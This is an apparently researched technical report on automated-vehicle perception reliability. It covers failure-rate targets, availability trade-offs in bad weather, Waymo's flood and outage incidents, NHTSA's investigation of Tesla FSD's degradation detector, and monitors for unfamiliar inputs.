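| *MTBF Model* | 10⁶ to 10⁷ | Collision, whatever part of the car is responsible |
| Weast | 10⁷ | Sensing failure that could lead to a crash |
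| Shashua, in Spencer | 5 × 10⁷ | At-fault crash caused by perception |
| Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues | 10⁹ | Safety-critical miss or ghost, with deaths as the benchmark |

The targets of 10⁷ and 10⁹ hours are closer than they look. If one crash in a hundred is fatal, a car that averages 10⁷ hours between crashes averages 10⁹ hours between fatal ones. BMW's illustrative figures give nearly that ratio, with 10 deaths among 900 casualties.

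The human baseline is also uncertain. Weast gives 50,000 hours between injury accidents, while Shashua gives the same figure between at-fault crashes of any severity, and these can't both be right for the same drivers and roads. A Mobileye essay that the Edge AI and Vision Alliance reposted as *The Challenge of Supporting AV at Scale* also gives 50,000 hours, but uses an average speed of 10 mph.

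The multiplier on the baseline comes mostly from fleet size. A passenger's risk on a given trip is the same whether the company runs a thousand cars or a million, so the argument from one accident an hour is about what the public and regulators will tolerate. A company can reasonably worry about that, but it doesn't follow that a small fleet could safely use a looser target.

Driver assistance operates at a much higher failure rate. According to Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond” / Amnon Shashua @ CES 2025*, Tesla's approach had started with 5 to 10 hours between failures. This estimate comes from Mobileye, a competitor. Such a rate is tolerable only if the driver catches nearly all the failures.

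### Tying a missed frame to a crash

*MTBF Model* starts with errors that are already severe, whereas *The missing link* starts with the crash and works down to the miss rate in a single frame. Each claim in its safety case is an upper limit on a probability, and arithmetic connects each limit to the one above it.

The top-level safety claim limits the probability of a crash caused by misperception. The developer divides this limit among known hazards, such as turning left in front of an oncoming car, and reserves part of it for unidentified hazards. For each hazard, the developer multiplies how often the situation arises, how often perception then makes a dangerous sequence of errors, and how often that sequence ends in a crash. The product must stay within the hazard's limit, which determines the permitted rate of dangerous error sequences. The developer then splits this rate by conditions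 that make perception harder and calculates what miss rate per frame would stay within it.

The paper's case study calculates a crash rate from a measured miss rate. A car approaches a stopped car at up to 40 km/h and can crash only if its detector misses the stopped car in at least 14 frames. The approach lasts at most 55 frames. In recorded city driving, a lidar detector missed the car ahead in 5.2% of 1,479 ordinary frames and in 4.5% of 67 frames of crowded scenes. To allow for sampling error, the researchers raised these to upper limits of 6.7% and 11%.

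If misses are independent, the chance of 14 or more in 55 frames is at most about 1 in 87,000 in ordinary scenes and 1 in 490 in crowded ones. Weighting these by how common each kind of scene is gives about 1 in 10,000 per approach. The researchers assume a stopped car every 500 metres, which means 80 approaches an hour and about 0.008 crashes an hour, or one every 125 hours. The paper gives the result per frame, as 2.2 × 10⁻⁷, which would compare well with the targets above if it were an hourly rate.

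Almost 90% of the calculated risk comes from crowded scenes, even though the detector did slightly better in them than in other scenes. The upper limit on the failure rate is higher for crowded scenes only because so few frames were available to test. More recordings of crowded scenes could therefore lower the calculated risk without any change to the detector.

The weak point of the derivation is its assumption that misses in different frames are independent. *The missing link* acknowledges that if the detector misses an unusual-looking car once, it will probably miss it in every later frame too. If that were true of all cars, the chance of failure would be about 7% per approach, and the calculated limit on the crash rate would rise from one crash in 125 hours to more than five crashes an hour. Counting failures over whole approaches would avoid the assumption but require far more data.

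The remainder is also difficult to justify. The paper suggests basing it on a US list of pre-crash scenarios that covers 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes, which leaves 0.6%. But that list describes how people crash, and a network that fails in clear daylight for no visible reason may crash in situations that human drivers handle without thinking.

### When a good average is not enough

Mobileye no longer treats a failure rate as sufficient. *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2024) sets two criteria. The mean time between failures must be at least as good as human statistics, and the system must eliminate unreasonable risk, with the company open about which risks it considers unreasonable.

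They argue that human driving statistics are a low bar because they include people who drive drunk or text at the wheel. They also argue that society expects more of drivers than a good record, since drivers owe other people a duty of care. Shashua's example in a 2025 talk was a baby lying on the road. Hardly any driver will ever meet one, so a car that ran over every such baby would have almost the same crash rate as a car that stopped, but nobody would accept that car.

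For a less extreme case, suppose an ADS detects everyone except wheelchair users. In a million hours, it has to brake for a wheelchair user five times and fails each time, and it causes one other crash. That makes six crashes, or one every 167,000 hours, which is less than a third of the crash rate in Shashua's human baseline. The car therefore meets the statistical criterion even though it hits every wheelchair user it has to brake for.

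Koopman and Widen, an engineer and a law professor, cite this kind of outcome as one reason to reject "safer than a human driver" as a sufficient test. Total risk can fall while it rises for some groups, such as wheelchair users, who do not benefit from the crashes the car avoids with everyone else.

Dividing the budget by situation helps only if someone lists wheelchair users as a separate situation. Even then, a system that never reacts to them would satisfy BMW's formula if the encounters were rare enough, as with the falling tree. The formula includes frequency and severity, but not whether a competent driver would have braked.

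The unreasonable-risk criterion does rule out this car. Driving Vision News reports that Mobileye has a category for reproducible errors, which the system does not notice but a tester can easily repeat on a track. Mobileye sorts these into unreasonable risks, such as the baby, and reasonable ones, such as two tyres going flat at once. The car would fail every time a tester put a dummy in a wheelchair on the track, and probably no one would call that risk reasonable.

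But the criterion works only for cases that someone thinks to test, and the company itself decides what passes. Publishing that standard at least lets others object to it. The tests could also easily miss a weaker version of the same fault. A car that failed to detect one wheelchair user in ten would probably pass a few track tests, and its average would look even better. To find that fault, the developer would need a separate limit on failures per encounter for wheelchair users, and enough encounters to check whether the car meets it.

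The criterion does not cover errors that a tester cannot reproduce. Mobileye puts unpredictable "AI bugs" in a separate category and relies on redundant subsystems to contain them. Failures without a visible cause often belong in this category. For these failures, the developer has only the overall rate to work with and still needs a way to measure it.

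## Availability and its trade-off with safety

A failure rate covers only the hours a car drives, so a company that keeps its cars in the depot whenever it rains can report a low rate without improving perception.

### From repair time to rainy hours

For a machine that breaks down and goes in for repair, engineers calculate availability as:

availability = uptime / (uptime + downtime)

If a radar unit runs for 2,000 hours on average before it fails, and a mechanic needs 20 hours to replace it, its availability is 2,000 / 2,020, or 99.0%.

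The formula also applies to a dirty camera, because cleaning is a kind of repair. Suppose road spray blocks a camera once every ten hours of driving. If the car washes the lens in 30 seconds, the camera is usable 99.9% of the time. If the dirt stays on until the car reaches its depot five hours later, it is usable only 67% of the time. Water jets, compressed air or small wipers remove dirt, while heating elements clear ice and condensation but not mud. A washer tank can run dry, and the wash itself blocks most of the camera's view. At 100 km/h the car covers more than 800 metres in those 30 seconds, so it has to rely on other sensors.

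Unlike a mechanical fault, an outage caused by heavy rain can't be shortened by repairs, and it affects many cars at once. In a fleet of 1,000 cars, 99% availability could mean that ten cars are out of service on any given day, or that all 1,000 are out of service on the same three or four days a year. Spare cars solve only the first problem, because in the second case they would be out of service too.

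Rain also makes it unclear what counts as intended operating time. If heavy rain is outside the ODD, the company can say that it never meant to drive in it and leave those hours out. A passenger who wants a ride in the rain would calculate it differently:

availability to the passenger = share of wanted hours inside the ODD × availability inside the ODD

If the operational design domain (ODD) covers 90% of the hours when a passenger wants to use the car, and the car works in 99% of those hours, it is available for about 89% of the hours they want it. The company can still truthfully report 99% availability by counting only the hours within the ODD.

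How much an ODD limit reduces availability depends on the location. *Evaluation of Remote Driver Performance in Urban Environment Operational Design Domains* (2025) describes a system in which a person drives the car remotely. Its ODD excluded rain, snow and ice, which reduced availability by almost nothing because the trials were in Las Vegas. It also excluded darkness, which rules out about half the hours in a year anywhere. Excluding snow would reduce availability far more in Denver, where Waymo launched in September 2026 but is still testing its cars in winter conditions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026).

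### Sensors, service and loss while driving

"Availability" can mean whether a sensor delivers usable data, whether the car offers its driving function, or whether the car can lose that function while driving. These can differ. For example, ice may block one camera while the car keeps driving with lidar and radar, and an operator may withdraw a fleet in a storm even though every sensor works.

An uptime percentage is a poor measure of the danger of losing perception while driving. A car whose perception drops out for one second in every hour is available 99.97% of the time, but at 130 km/h it travels 36 metres without perception during each dropout. A car that fails to start one day in ten is only 90% available, but the failure injures nobody because the car is parked. A developer therefore needs a separate limit on how often the function may fail per hour of use.

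Under ISO 26262, a safety-related availability requirement applies where losing a function is itself the hazard. Traditional car electronics are fail-silent, meaning they switch off when they detect a fault. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) points out that the standard's first edition rested on the tacit assumption that switching off would leave the vehicle safe, which is false for a car with nobody driving. The second edition, published later that year, added guidance on functions that must keep running.

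A driver assistance system can switch off after a failure because the driver can take over, so *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) treats this response, called fail-silence, as normal. An ADS has to be fail-operational, meaning that it keeps working through the fault for long enough to reach a safe state. *System Reliability Engineering in the Age of Industry 4.0* (2024) adds a middle option, fail-degraded, in which a system keeps working at reduced capacity. For example, an ADS might slow down after losing a camera.

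ISO 26262 covers faults, not the effects of rain on a working camera. A second camera meets the availability requirement if the first one breaks, but heavy rain can blind both.

### Two shut-off thresholds on the same car

Suppose passengers want a million hours of driving from a fleet, and its perception system makes dangerous errors at the following invented rates:

| Weather | Hours wanted | Errors per million hours | Expected errors |
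|---|---|---|---|
| Clear or light rain | 900,000 | 2 | 1.8 |
| Moderate rain | 80,000 | 50 | 4 |
| Heavy rain | 20,000 | 1,000 | 20 |

The operator can stop the cars only in heavy rain, or already in moderate rain:

| Cars stop in | Availability | Expected errors | Hours between errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy rain only | 98% | 5.8 | 169,000 |
| Moderate and heavy rain | 90% | 1.8 | 500,000 |

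The same network looks three times as reliable with the stricter threshold. The earlier worked example allowed one relevant perception error every 400,000 hours. The fleet meets that requirement with the strict threshold but misses it by a wide margin with the loose one.

The strict threshold's effect on safety depends on how passengers travel when the cars are unavailable. If one error in five causes a severe crash, as in the earlier example, the cars would have one severe crash every 100,000 hours in moderate rain. Passengers who drive themselves home and have severe crashes more often than that are worse off, even though the company's safety record has improved.

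All the errors that remain under the strict threshold happen in clear weather or light rain. Tightening the rain limit further would prevent few of them, so this method does little to prevent failures without a visible cause.

In practice, an operator would apply the threshold to the car's estimate of its own perception quality. That estimate is sometimes wrong, so the operator would gain less safety than a perfect estimate would allow for the same loss of service.

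### Losing perception at speed

If perception becomes too poor during a trip, the car can hand over to a person, slow down or stop. All three take time, and the car needs some perception throughout.

A car can hand over control only if a person is ready to drive. If that person needs ten seconds to put down a phone and take the wheel, a level 3 car at 130 km/h travels 360 metres before they do. Handovers therefore work better when fog thickens gradually than when the sensors suddenly fail. The person may also take over without understanding the traffic, or not respond at all. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a European safety group submitted a proposal on this to a UN working group in October 2026. According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), it would require the ADS to abandon the handover and stop the car if the person is not suitably engaged when the time runs out.

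Slowing down works if the car can still see some way ahead. It has to be able to stop within that distance:

speed × reaction time + speed² / (2 × braking) ≤ distance seen

A car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared can drive at up to 72 km/h if it sees 50 metres ahead and must be able to stop within that distance. If it sees only 25 metres, the limit is about 49 km/h, which is reasonable in town but risks a rear-end collision on a motorway.

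Bad weather increases stopping distance as well as reducing visibility. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) gives an ODD for a German motorway that allows wind up to about 74 km/h and a friction coefficient as low as 0.15, roughly that of ice. On that surface, a car travelling at 72 km/h needs almost 150 metres to stop.

Regulators call the last resort a minimal risk condition. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Order to Adopt* defines it as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The definition does not say where the car should stop. Reaching the roadside usually means changing lanes, so the car has to see the neighbouring lane and find a free space. Stopping in lane requires less of the perception system but leaves an obstacle in the road, possibly in the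 same fog that made the car stop. Even stopping in lane takes nine seconds and about 160 metres under moderate braking from 130 km/h.

The risk that these stops add is easy to write down:

crashes per hour = losses of perception per hour × chance that the response ends in a crash

If a car loses perception once every 1,000 hours, and one in 1,000 of its responses to that loss ends in a severe crash, it has one severe crash every million hours. That alone would use up the whole target in the earlier example, before counting crashes caused by missed pedestrians. In the rain threshold example, stopping in moderate rain prevents about 0.8 severe crashes. If it also adds 16,000 stops on the road, it causes more severe crashes than it prevents once more than one stop in 20,000 leads to a severe crash.

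### Storms and floods

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car drove into floodwater in San Antonio, Texas, and the water swept it into a creek, according to AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026). Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) says that the car detected potentially untraversable water on a 40 mph road but proceeded at reduced speed.

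Perception may still have contributed. Glen Chou of Georgia Tech told WSB-TV, in *Waymo pauses service in another state after Atlanta flooding issue* (2026), that the cars have difficulty estimating the depth of a puddle. If a car detects water ahead but can't tell how deep it is, its planner must either stop the car at every large puddle or occasionally drive it into a flood.

Waymo's interim remedy reduced availability. On the day of the incident, the company narrowed the approved operating conditions of all 3,791 affected systems. It used weather-related controls and map changes to keep the cars off fast roads when and where the risk of flooding was higher. Waymo was still working on a final remedy when it filed the report in May.

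Such limits work only if the operator knows about the weather in time. Waymo told CBS News that one of its empty vehicles got stuck in deep water in Atlanta on 20 May before the National Weather Service had issued any warning (*Waymo expands service pause affecting Atlanta to 4 Texas cities*). The company then suspended service in Atlanta, Nashville and four Texas cities.

The same thing happened in San Francisco on 18 November, when 58.7 mm of rain fell on the city centre, the most for that date since 1918. Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026) reports that Waymo monitored the storm for hours and reduced its fleet, but did not suspend service until after 11 a.m. At least five cars got stuck in flooded streets. Waymo suspended service before the next storm, at 4 a.m. on 23 November, and gave no date for resuming.

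These suspensions are weak evidence about perception. Waymo attributed its 23 November pause to severe storm forecasts, exceptionally high tides and public safety advisories, according to WSB Radio's *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). The city had asked residents to avoid unnecessary travel, so a careful human driver might have stayed at home too. Waymo's pause on 25 December 2025 likewise followed an official flash flood warning.

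On 11 November 2026 the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways because they kept entering active construction zones. Of the suspensions, this one has the most plausible link to perception, and it was unrelated to weather. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that three of the cars drove into the same closure on US Route 101. Waymo then restricted freeway driving in its other markets.

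Waymo had already recalled 3,871 systems over this problem in June. CBS attributes that recall to software that failed to recognise ramp closures and construction zones, which would be a perception failure. In its acknowledgement letter, NHTSA (2026) says only that the software may let the car enter a closed zone, which could result from either a perception failure or a planning failure.

### The San Francisco power cut and the Wuhan outage

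On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes requests confirmation from a remote assistant before crossing and waits for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests created a backlog.

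A backlog like this grows quickly once requests arrive faster than the assistants can answer them. If 60 requests arrive each minute and the assistants can answer 50, then after half an hour 300 cars are waiting, and a new request takes six minutes to reach the front of the queue.

Waymo (2026) reports in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They logged 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. In over 96% of cases the car later drove on by itself, and staff or first responders retrieved the rest. Waymo adds that the total includes stops for ordinary congestion. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, mistakes the number of stops for the number of cars when it describes the event as over 1,500 stalled robotaxis.

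The cars stopped mainly because there was too little remote assistance. By Waymo's account, they recognised most of the dark signals. But the cars also use a threshold to decide when to ask for help, and Waymo says it set this threshold cautiously during its early deployment. A small fleet could ask often without overwhelming the remote staff. When hundreds of cars met the same power cut, they made more requests than the staff could promptly answer, and some cars were left standing in the road.

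SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) records 42 reported incidents with automated cars between 2 p.m. and midnight that day, against six on the previous Saturday. One stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the calls, mostly on hold. Waymo suspended service at about 5:55 p.m., which stopped new trips but did not move cars that were already stuck, and reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m.

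On 31 March 2026, more than 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped in traffic in Wuhan. Some passengers were afraid to get out because their car was in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). Police found a system malfunction and no injuries.

A Chinese commentary, 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), attributes the outage to a lost connection with Baidu's cloud servers, which triggered the cars' minimal-risk response and stopped them where they were. If that explanation is right, the cars stopped in live traffic while their perception was working. The commentary also reports several rear-end collisions. The service was still suspended 100 days later, which alone would keep its availability for the year below 73%. The length of the downtime depended much more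 on regaining the city's trust than on restoring the connection.

### What operators publish about availability

Waymo at first refused to give the number of stoppages in the San Francisco power cut, citing trade secrets at a hearing in January (Axios, *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*, 2026). Three weeks later it voluntarily released the totals, but still claimed confidentiality for the stoppage data in its quarterly reports. SFMTA says that without those reports it cannot tell how long each stop lasted or whether it was near a fire station or a tram line.

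The closest regularly published figure to availability is the share of ride requests that Waymo fulfils in California. Robotaxi Tracker's *CPUC Quarterly Reports* puts it between 95.0% and 95.9% in each quarter of 2025. This is a poor measure of availability because passengers who see in the app that service has stopped may never make a request. The share rose from 95.3% to 95.5% in the last quarter, even though that quarter included both the power cut and the Christmas Day pause. An operator could also miss requests because it has too few cars.

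The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists system failures, vehicle immobilizations and miles travelled among the data companies must report under the state's new rules. The additional data should help measure loss of function on the road. They would still provide little information about service that a company never offers. If it keeps its fleet in the depot on a stormy day, it has no immobilized cars to report.

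## Whether the system notices that it sees badly

An operator can keep its fleet out of a forecast storm, but a car that comes over a crest into low sun has to detect for itself that it can no longer see well. This is called degradation detection. In driver assistance it mainly warns the driver, but in an ADS it has to make the car slow down or stop.

### Misses and false alarms

A degradation detector is a classifier that scores how poor perception seems to be, using camera images and sometimes other signals, such as how often the tracker loses objects. If the score passes a threshold, the car acts. The detector can therefore miss a degraded state or raise an alarm when perception is fine.

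The two are linked because clear and degraded scenes can get similar scores. A pale winter sky looks a bit like fog, and thin fog looks a bit like a clear day. Suppose a car drives for 60,000 minutes (1,000 hours) and visibility is poor in 600 of them. The detector's scores average 0 in clear minutes and 3 in poor ones, and in both groups they follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is general:

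| Threshold | Poor minutes missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 40 | 3,968 | 12% |
| 2 | 95 | 1,351 | 27% |
| 3 | 300 | 80 | 79% |

At the lowest threshold, the driver gets about four false warnings an hour, and most people would soon ignore them. At the highest threshold, false warnings come about once every 12 hours, but the detector misses half of the poor minutes.

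A better detector can reduce both misses and false alarms. If poor minutes scored 4 on average instead of 3, the highest threshold would miss 95 of them rather than 300, with the same 80 false alarms. A developer that reports fewer false alarms may have improved the detector or just raised the threshold, and readers need the number of misses to tell which.

The appropriate threshold depends on the consequences of each type of error. A false alarm in an ADS reduces availability, and any braking it triggers may surprise the driver behind. US regulators have recently been fairly relaxed about unexpected braking in driver assistance. According to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026), NHTSA ended that investigation on 2 July because the demonstrated hazard was low. A missed degradation can leave a car travelling at full speed towards something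 it cannot detect.

### The timing condition

Even a correct warning is useless if it comes too late. The car needs:

time to recognise + time to warn + time to respond < distance to the hazard / speed

At 31 metres per second (about 70 mph) with 60 metres of visibility, a car reaches a stopped vehicle 1.9 seconds after the vehicle comes into view.

Abbaspour and colleagues sketch a rule for a hands-off motorway driver-assistance function that gives plausible values for the first two terms. The function computes its confidence five times a second, so recognition takes up to 0.2 seconds, and the alert has to start within another 0.1 seconds. If the driver then needs 1.5 seconds to start braking, the total is 1.8 seconds, just under 1.9, and the car is only about 4 metres from the stopped vehicle. Braking at 7 metres per second squared over that distance reduces the impact speed from 31 to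 30 metres per second.

The response therefore has to include braking as well as reaction. Stopping from 31 metres per second takes about 69 metres, which is farther than the car can see. Even with no delay, it would hit the stopped vehicle at 11 metres per second. With a delay of 1.8 seconds it needs 124 metres, so the response has to start about two seconds before the stopped vehicle comes into view.

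The detector therefore has to react to the fog itself, because by the time perception has trouble with a particular object, it is too late. If the detector recognises the fog early, the car or the driver can slow down to a speed that suits the visibility. On a dry road with 60 metres of visibility, that speed is about 68 km/h if a warned driver has to brake, or 97 km/h if the car brakes by itself within 0.3 seconds.

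Timing also worsens the trade-off between misses and false alarms. A common way to suppress false alarms is to wait until the score has stayed above the threshold for several images in a row. At ten images a second, waiting for ten images uses up one of the 1.9 seconds. An alarm raised half a second before a crash is technically a correct detection, but a fair count of errors would have to treat very late alarms as misses.

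### NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's FSD

Late warnings are central to NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's FSD, a driver assistance system that relies on cameras alone. The investigation covers FSD (Supervised) and its predecessor, FSD Beta. NHTSA opened it on 17 October 2024 after four crashes in which a Tesla had entered an area of reduced visibility with FSD engaged. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) gives sun glare, fog and airborne dust as examples of what reduced visibility. One car struck and killed a pedestrian, and another crash reportedly caused an injury. About 2.4 million cars had the system.

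NHTSA initially asked whether FSD reacts appropriately when visibility drops. By March 2026 it had narrowed its focus to the degradation detector, particularly whether it recognises the degraded state and warns the driver. Tesla had introduced the detector in mid-2021, when it began to phase out radar, and delivered it to existing cars as a software update.

The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA seven months later, on 27 June 2024, and began work on an update to the detector the next day, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). By the time that document closed the first phase of the investigation, NHTSA had identified nine crashes, including the fatal one. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not alert the driver until immediately before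 impact.

Tesla's responses also revealed other crashes in similar environments in which the system had failed to detect that its perception was degraded or had warned too late for the driver to react. In each of these crashes, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it, so perception and the monitoring of it had both failed.

Tesla told NHTSA that its update may have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed at the time. This is weak support for the update, because "may have affected" could mean an earlier warning rather than a prevented crash, and by Tesla's own analysis the update would have made no difference in the other six. NHTSA did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it.

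On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case from a preliminary evaluation to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that can lead to a recall. NHTSA's opening notice (2026) gives the number of cars as 3,203,754. It also extends the concern to the updated detector as well as the original, and adds six recent incidents that may be related.

The nine crashes cannot provide a miss rate, because NHTSA does not learn about the many times when the detector warned in time or when a driver noticed the fog and took over without a warning. The 3.2 million cars cannot serve as the denominator either, because an owner may use FSD every day or never.

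The count may also be too low. Tesla described limitations in its data and labelling that prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes in which FSD was engaged, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting for part of the period. According to a letter to NHTSA from Senator Markey's office, Tesla's automated reporting also receives no data if a crash is severe enough to destroy the car's communication system. Some of the worst crashes could therefore be missing.

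### What the driver is supposed to notice

If a manufacturer excludes dense fog from a system's ODD, the fog still has to be detected. An ADS must do this itself, whereas FSD relies on the driver. NHTSA wrote in *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024) that the drivers in the first four crashes may not have known they were responsible for choosing suitable conditions.

A driver can see fog but not how much it has reduced the camera's detection range. The camera may be affected more or less than the driver's own vision. Low sun that a person blocks with a visor could wash out a large part of a camera image, but a camera may also pick out a dark shape that a dazzled driver misses. Watching FSD handle light fog well gives a driver little basis for guessing the density at which it stops working.

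Tesla's publicity could also affect how closely drivers watch. NHTSA has asked Tesla whether 15 public statements and videos are accurate, including a post that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, Elon Musk replied to a post about FSD struggling in fog, rain and direct sunlight by saying that it can operate in all conditions. In a third, he told a user who asked about texting while driving with FSD engaged that it was allowed depending on the surrounding traffic. A driver looking at a phone would need much longer than the 1.5 seconds in the example above.

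### What NHTSA asked for in July 2026

The statements are one item in NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, the day NHTSA closed the braking case. Its 24 requests cover nearly everything an outsider would need to evaluate a degradation detector.

NHTSA asks how far away FSD can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, and how accurately it measures their relative speed. For conditions that vary in severity, NHTSA also asks how severe they were for each figure, such as how dense the fog was, because a detection distance in fog means little without the density.

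It also divides the timing condition into four intervals. Tesla has to report the time from when an obscurity comes into view to when the system recognises it, from recognition to the decision to stay engaged or hand over, from detection to the alert, and from the alert to disengagement. Tesla must also describe any braking or steering around the moment of disengagement. If the system switches off in fog without slowing down, the driver has to take over at full speed.

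Another request is for the reduced-visibility conditions that the system cannot recognise at all. Tesla can report only the conditions it knows about, such as those engineers found in testing or after a crash.

In the letter, NHTSA asks for the thresholds used in two versions of the detector, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker", and for each version's counts of correct alarms, false alarms, correct silences and misses. An engineer could use these counts to calculate each version's miss rate and false alarm rate, and see whether the update improved the detector or only moved the threshold. NHTSA also asks how many training and test images show fog, glare or airborne dust.

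NHTSA has also asked Tesla about every update since April 2023 that reduced false detections and unnecessary braking in poor visibility. Tesla must state how it made each change, for example by adjusting a threshold or adding training data, and whether the change made missed detections more common. NHTSA has not said that any of them did.

The last step is alerting the driver. In 2024 Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA asked why, and what testing Tesla had done on how well drivers recognise the need to intervene. A silent yellow message makes false alarms less irritating, but a driver looking at the road or a phone is more likely to miss a real warning. The change would not affect the detector's error counts, even if drivers responded later.

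### Photon counting and Tesla's replies

Tesla's main public answer to the glare problem is "direct photon counting". According to NHTSA, Tesla called this a breakthrough on an April 2025 earnings call and said it eliminates the degradation its cameras experience in glare.

The name suggests that the network uses raw measurements of the light at each pixel instead of a processed image. This could help because processing compresses a very wide range of brightness into a narrower one, which can turn both a bright sky and a pale truck the same white. Their raw values might still differ. But once a pixel has received more light than it can measure, its raw value is at the maximum regardless of what is in front of the camera. Fog and dust scatter light before it reaches the lens, so Tesla's statement about glare does not cover them, even if it is completely right.

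Tesla has given NHTSA some evidence. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) accompanied a presentation on photon counting that included data captured in low visibility. Tesla argued that releasing the material it had marked confidential would help its competitors. Two weeks later, NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) recorded that another response from Tesla was entirely confidential and had no public version. The trade outlet Land Line reported in *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* that nearly all of the 55 documents on NHTSA's investigation page were either completely redacted or contained Tesla's redaction requests.

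In its July letter, NHTSA asks for test results on photon counting, which is meant to improve the picture. It also asks which cars and software versions have it, and for an assessment of whether it would have helped in each crash. That assessment would be separate from Tesla's estimate of three crashes in nine, which concerned the update to the degradation detector, meant to recognise when the picture is poor. NHTSA also asks whether Tesla changed the detector's thresholds because of photon counting. If Tesla made the detector less sensitive because it expected glare to matter less, the benefit would depend on the new cameras or software working as well as hoped.

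Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. On 6 August, NHTSA extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the requests, including those on photon counting, driver alerts, individual crashes and false alarms (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). The August deadline still applied to the requests on detection distances, the conditions the system cannot recognise, the detector's error counts and the change from red to yellow. No public version of the answers has appeared, and neither has any later decision. In October, Digital Trends still described the investigation as under way (*Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, 2026).

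### Monitors for unfamiliar inputs

Perception can also become unreliable in perfect visibility when the scene contains something the network has not learned to handle. An overturned truck, for example, looks little like the trucks in most training images. Developers therefore use monitors that estimate how much an input differs from the training data, a technique called out-of-distribution detection.

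One method uses the network's internal numbers. Each training image produces a list of them, and similar images produce similar lists. For a single number, the monitor could calculate:

distance = |new value − training average| / training standard deviation

A distance of 1 is ordinary, and a distance of 6 suggests that the input is unusual. Practical versions of this measure combine hundreds of numbers and account for how they vary together.

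Another method is to compress and reconstruct an image, as the anomaly filter does in SMIRK, the simulated driver assistance system. The filter removed most false alarms from the network, but it also rejected many of the network's correct detections of the construction worker.

The network can therefore be right about an unfamiliar input and wrong about a familiar one. SMIRK's filter also checks only objects that the network has detected, so it cannot catch a missed pedestrian. A monitor that checks the whole image avoids this limit, but it may miss a small unfamiliar object against a large familiar background.

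### Confidence and consistency

A simpler monitor uses the network's own confidence. A classifier gives each class a raw score, z, and usually turns the scores into probabilities like this:

probability of class i = exp(zᵢ) / sum of exp(z) over all classes

Suppose the raw scores for pedestrian, cyclist and vehicle are 8, 2 and 1. The formula gives a 99.7% probability of a pedestrian. If an unfamiliar object gets scores of 3, −3 and −4, the evidence for every class is weaker, but the probability of a pedestrian is still 99.7% because only the differences between scores matter. The probabilities also have to add up to 1, so the formula divides all of the probability among the three classes even when the object belongs to none of them.

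Developers can calibrate confidence scores so that, for example, 90% of detections with 90% confidence are correct. This calibration holds on average for data similar to the data they used, but the scores can be badly wrong in glare or for a rare type of road user. Confidence scores are even less useful when the system misses an object, because an undetected pedestrian has no low score that could trigger an alarm.

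Comparing the outputs of several separately trained networks can reveal some of these errors, but not mistakes that the networks have all learned from the same training images.

Consistency over time is often a better clue. A car cannot leave the road in the tenth of a second between two images, so if it disappears from the system's output, the system has made an error. In the 2018 Tempe crash, a prototype ADS had changed the woman's label twice by 4.2 seconds before impact. A monitor that slowed the car after the second change would have acted when the car was still about 80 metres from her, and the car needed about 26 metres to stop.

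Labels also change for distant bushes, parked bicycles and plastic bags, so a car that braked for every unstable label would brake constantly. Like a fog detector, the monitor would need a threshold, and setting it would involve the same trade-off.

### Confident errors in clear light

A detector of poor visibility responds to signs such as low contrast, blur or areas of pure white. When a network misses a stopped car on a clear day, the image has none of these, so the detector scores it like any other clear image and raises an alarm only at its false-alarm rate.

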